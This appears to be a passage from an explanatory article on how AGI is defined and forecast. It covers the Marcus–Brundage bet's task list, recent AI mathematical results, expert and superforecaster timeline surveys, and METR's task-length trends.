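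| | Task | Human level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow an unseen film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters | Ordinary adult |
| 2 | Do much the same for a new novel, going beyond the literal text | Ordinary adult |
| 3 | Write short biographies and obituaries to New York Times standard without inventing facts | Ordinary adult |
| 4 | Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it | Ordinary adult |
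| 5 | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert |
| 6 | Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert | Expert |
| 7 | Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, both fiction and non-fiction | Best humans |
| 8 | Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar | Best humans |
| 9 | Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | Best humans |
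| 10 | Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check | Best humans |

For tasks 7 to 9, the system must work with little or no human involvement. Several tasks originated in a bet that Marcus offered Musk in 2022. The list for that bet (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022) also required competent cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, but the later wager leaves out physical tasks so that the result doesn't depend on advances in robot hardware.

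Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have bet on whether AI can do eight tasks. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needed to be more than about 91% confident of winning to expect a gain (20,000/22,000). In January 2025, the 54 people forecasting on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave him a 17% chance.

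A panel of judges that both men agree on has broad discretion and can take months to decide. A task can count even if no company has attempted it, as long as it is technically feasible with roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Some tailoring is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

Officially, AI has not met any of the tasks, since only the judges can rule that it has. On the day of Astra's release, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded on any of them. But he is a party to the bet, and the evidence for task 10 has since become very strong. The AGI Society reports that Astra turned OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check. Alpöge and Claude produced their proof of the Riemann hypothesis in such a form from the start. Neither achievement meets the wager's requirement of 20 successes out of 20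 papers from different areas of mathematics, but it would now be surprising if AI couldn't meet it within the budget.

The case for task 9 is weaker. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, so it is hard to say that there was little or no human involvement, and mathematicians don't yet know whether the proof contains ideas that will change their field. These results are more than impressive enough, though, and the judges could decide that mathematics counts as science even though it has no Nobel Prize.

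For task 4, Astra's success with the ARC games is good evidence that it can solve short, turn-based puzzles, but "almost any new video game" includes fast and visually complicated ones. Task 6 looks further off than program length alone suggests. Models can write far more than 10,000 lines, but the best score on FrontierCode 2.0 was 49.1%, far from reliably bug-free work.

An AI can fail only two of the ten tasks, so even a system that did all six at the ordinary and expert levels would need to do two of the four hardest. One could be task 10, but the other would have to be a book, a screenplay or a discovery at the level of the major prizes. One reader of the wager objected that this would show substantially more than AGI, which is right under any definition based on typical or even skilled adults. By Marcus and Brundage's own classification, an ordinary adult might manage four tasks, half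 the eight required.

The two men agreed that completing eight tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality, which makes it a sufficient condition for AGI but not a necessary one. If AI manages only seven, Marcus wins the bet, but the system might still match educated adults across the whole range of mental work. According to the AGI Society, Marcus cited these criteria in his reply to Huang. They help show what Huang left out, but failing to meet them doesn't prove that a system isn't AGI.

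### How the definition moves the date

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for one of the most carefully specified definitions. In April and May 2026, the institute asked a panel about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The standard is human performance in 2025, so the list of work does not shrink as machines take it over.

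The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

News reports can easily omit the assumption. If the experts' medians are treated as one person's forecast, the milestone has a 20% chance of being reached by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and becomes more likely than not by around 2057. The event being forecast is also agreement among panellists, which could come some years after the system itself.

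Forecasts for other definitions range from 2028 to the next century.

| Who made the forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg of DeepMind, 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 2028 |
| Metaculus users, 2025 | Metaculus's weakly general and general AI | About 2030 |
| Manifold traders, April 2026 | Metaculus's general AI | 2036 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | 2047 |
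| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labour | 2116 |

Forecasts that use lower standards mostly give earlier dates, so Legg's 2028 and the experts' 2050 don't contradict each other. But the definitions can't explain the whole 22-year gap, because the forecasters are different people. The two dates from AI researchers are better evidence of how the definition affects the date, since both come from the same survey, although the later one also depends on firms putting the technology to use.

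Some of the differences have little to do with definitions. The standard of outperforming people at every task is stricter than the institute's, yet its median date is three years earlier. Manifold's date is about six years later than the Metaculus figure for essentially the same criteria. Part of that gap may arise because Manifold reports an expected value, which a few very late dates can pull upwards. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training often disagree widely about the same data, even when they use the same definition.

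FutureSearch tried to remove the effect of differing definitions by comparing individual forecasters under a single one, that AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its author admits that this definition is a stretch for some of the forecasters. It still makes it easier to see when they change their minds. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, for example, moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic.

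The institute's panel gave its forecasts before the mathematical results of the summer and autumn, and another of its forecasts already looks too cautious. The median expert expected AI to reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks by 2030, and superforecasters expected this by 2028. In November, METR estimated that the best models could complete tasks that take people a working week with 50% success. On the simplest version of METR's curve, that corresponds to 80% success on tasks of about 10 hours, which would mean the experts' milestone arrived more than three years early.

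That is a reason to expect the panel's date for AGI to move earlier too, though probably by less. Software is one of the fields where models improve fastest, but the institute's definition covers every non-physical occupation, so the date would be delayed if the best people stayed ahead in even one of them. The cost limit is a smaller obstacle. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a system that at first cost 65 times as much as human labour would meet it within a year.
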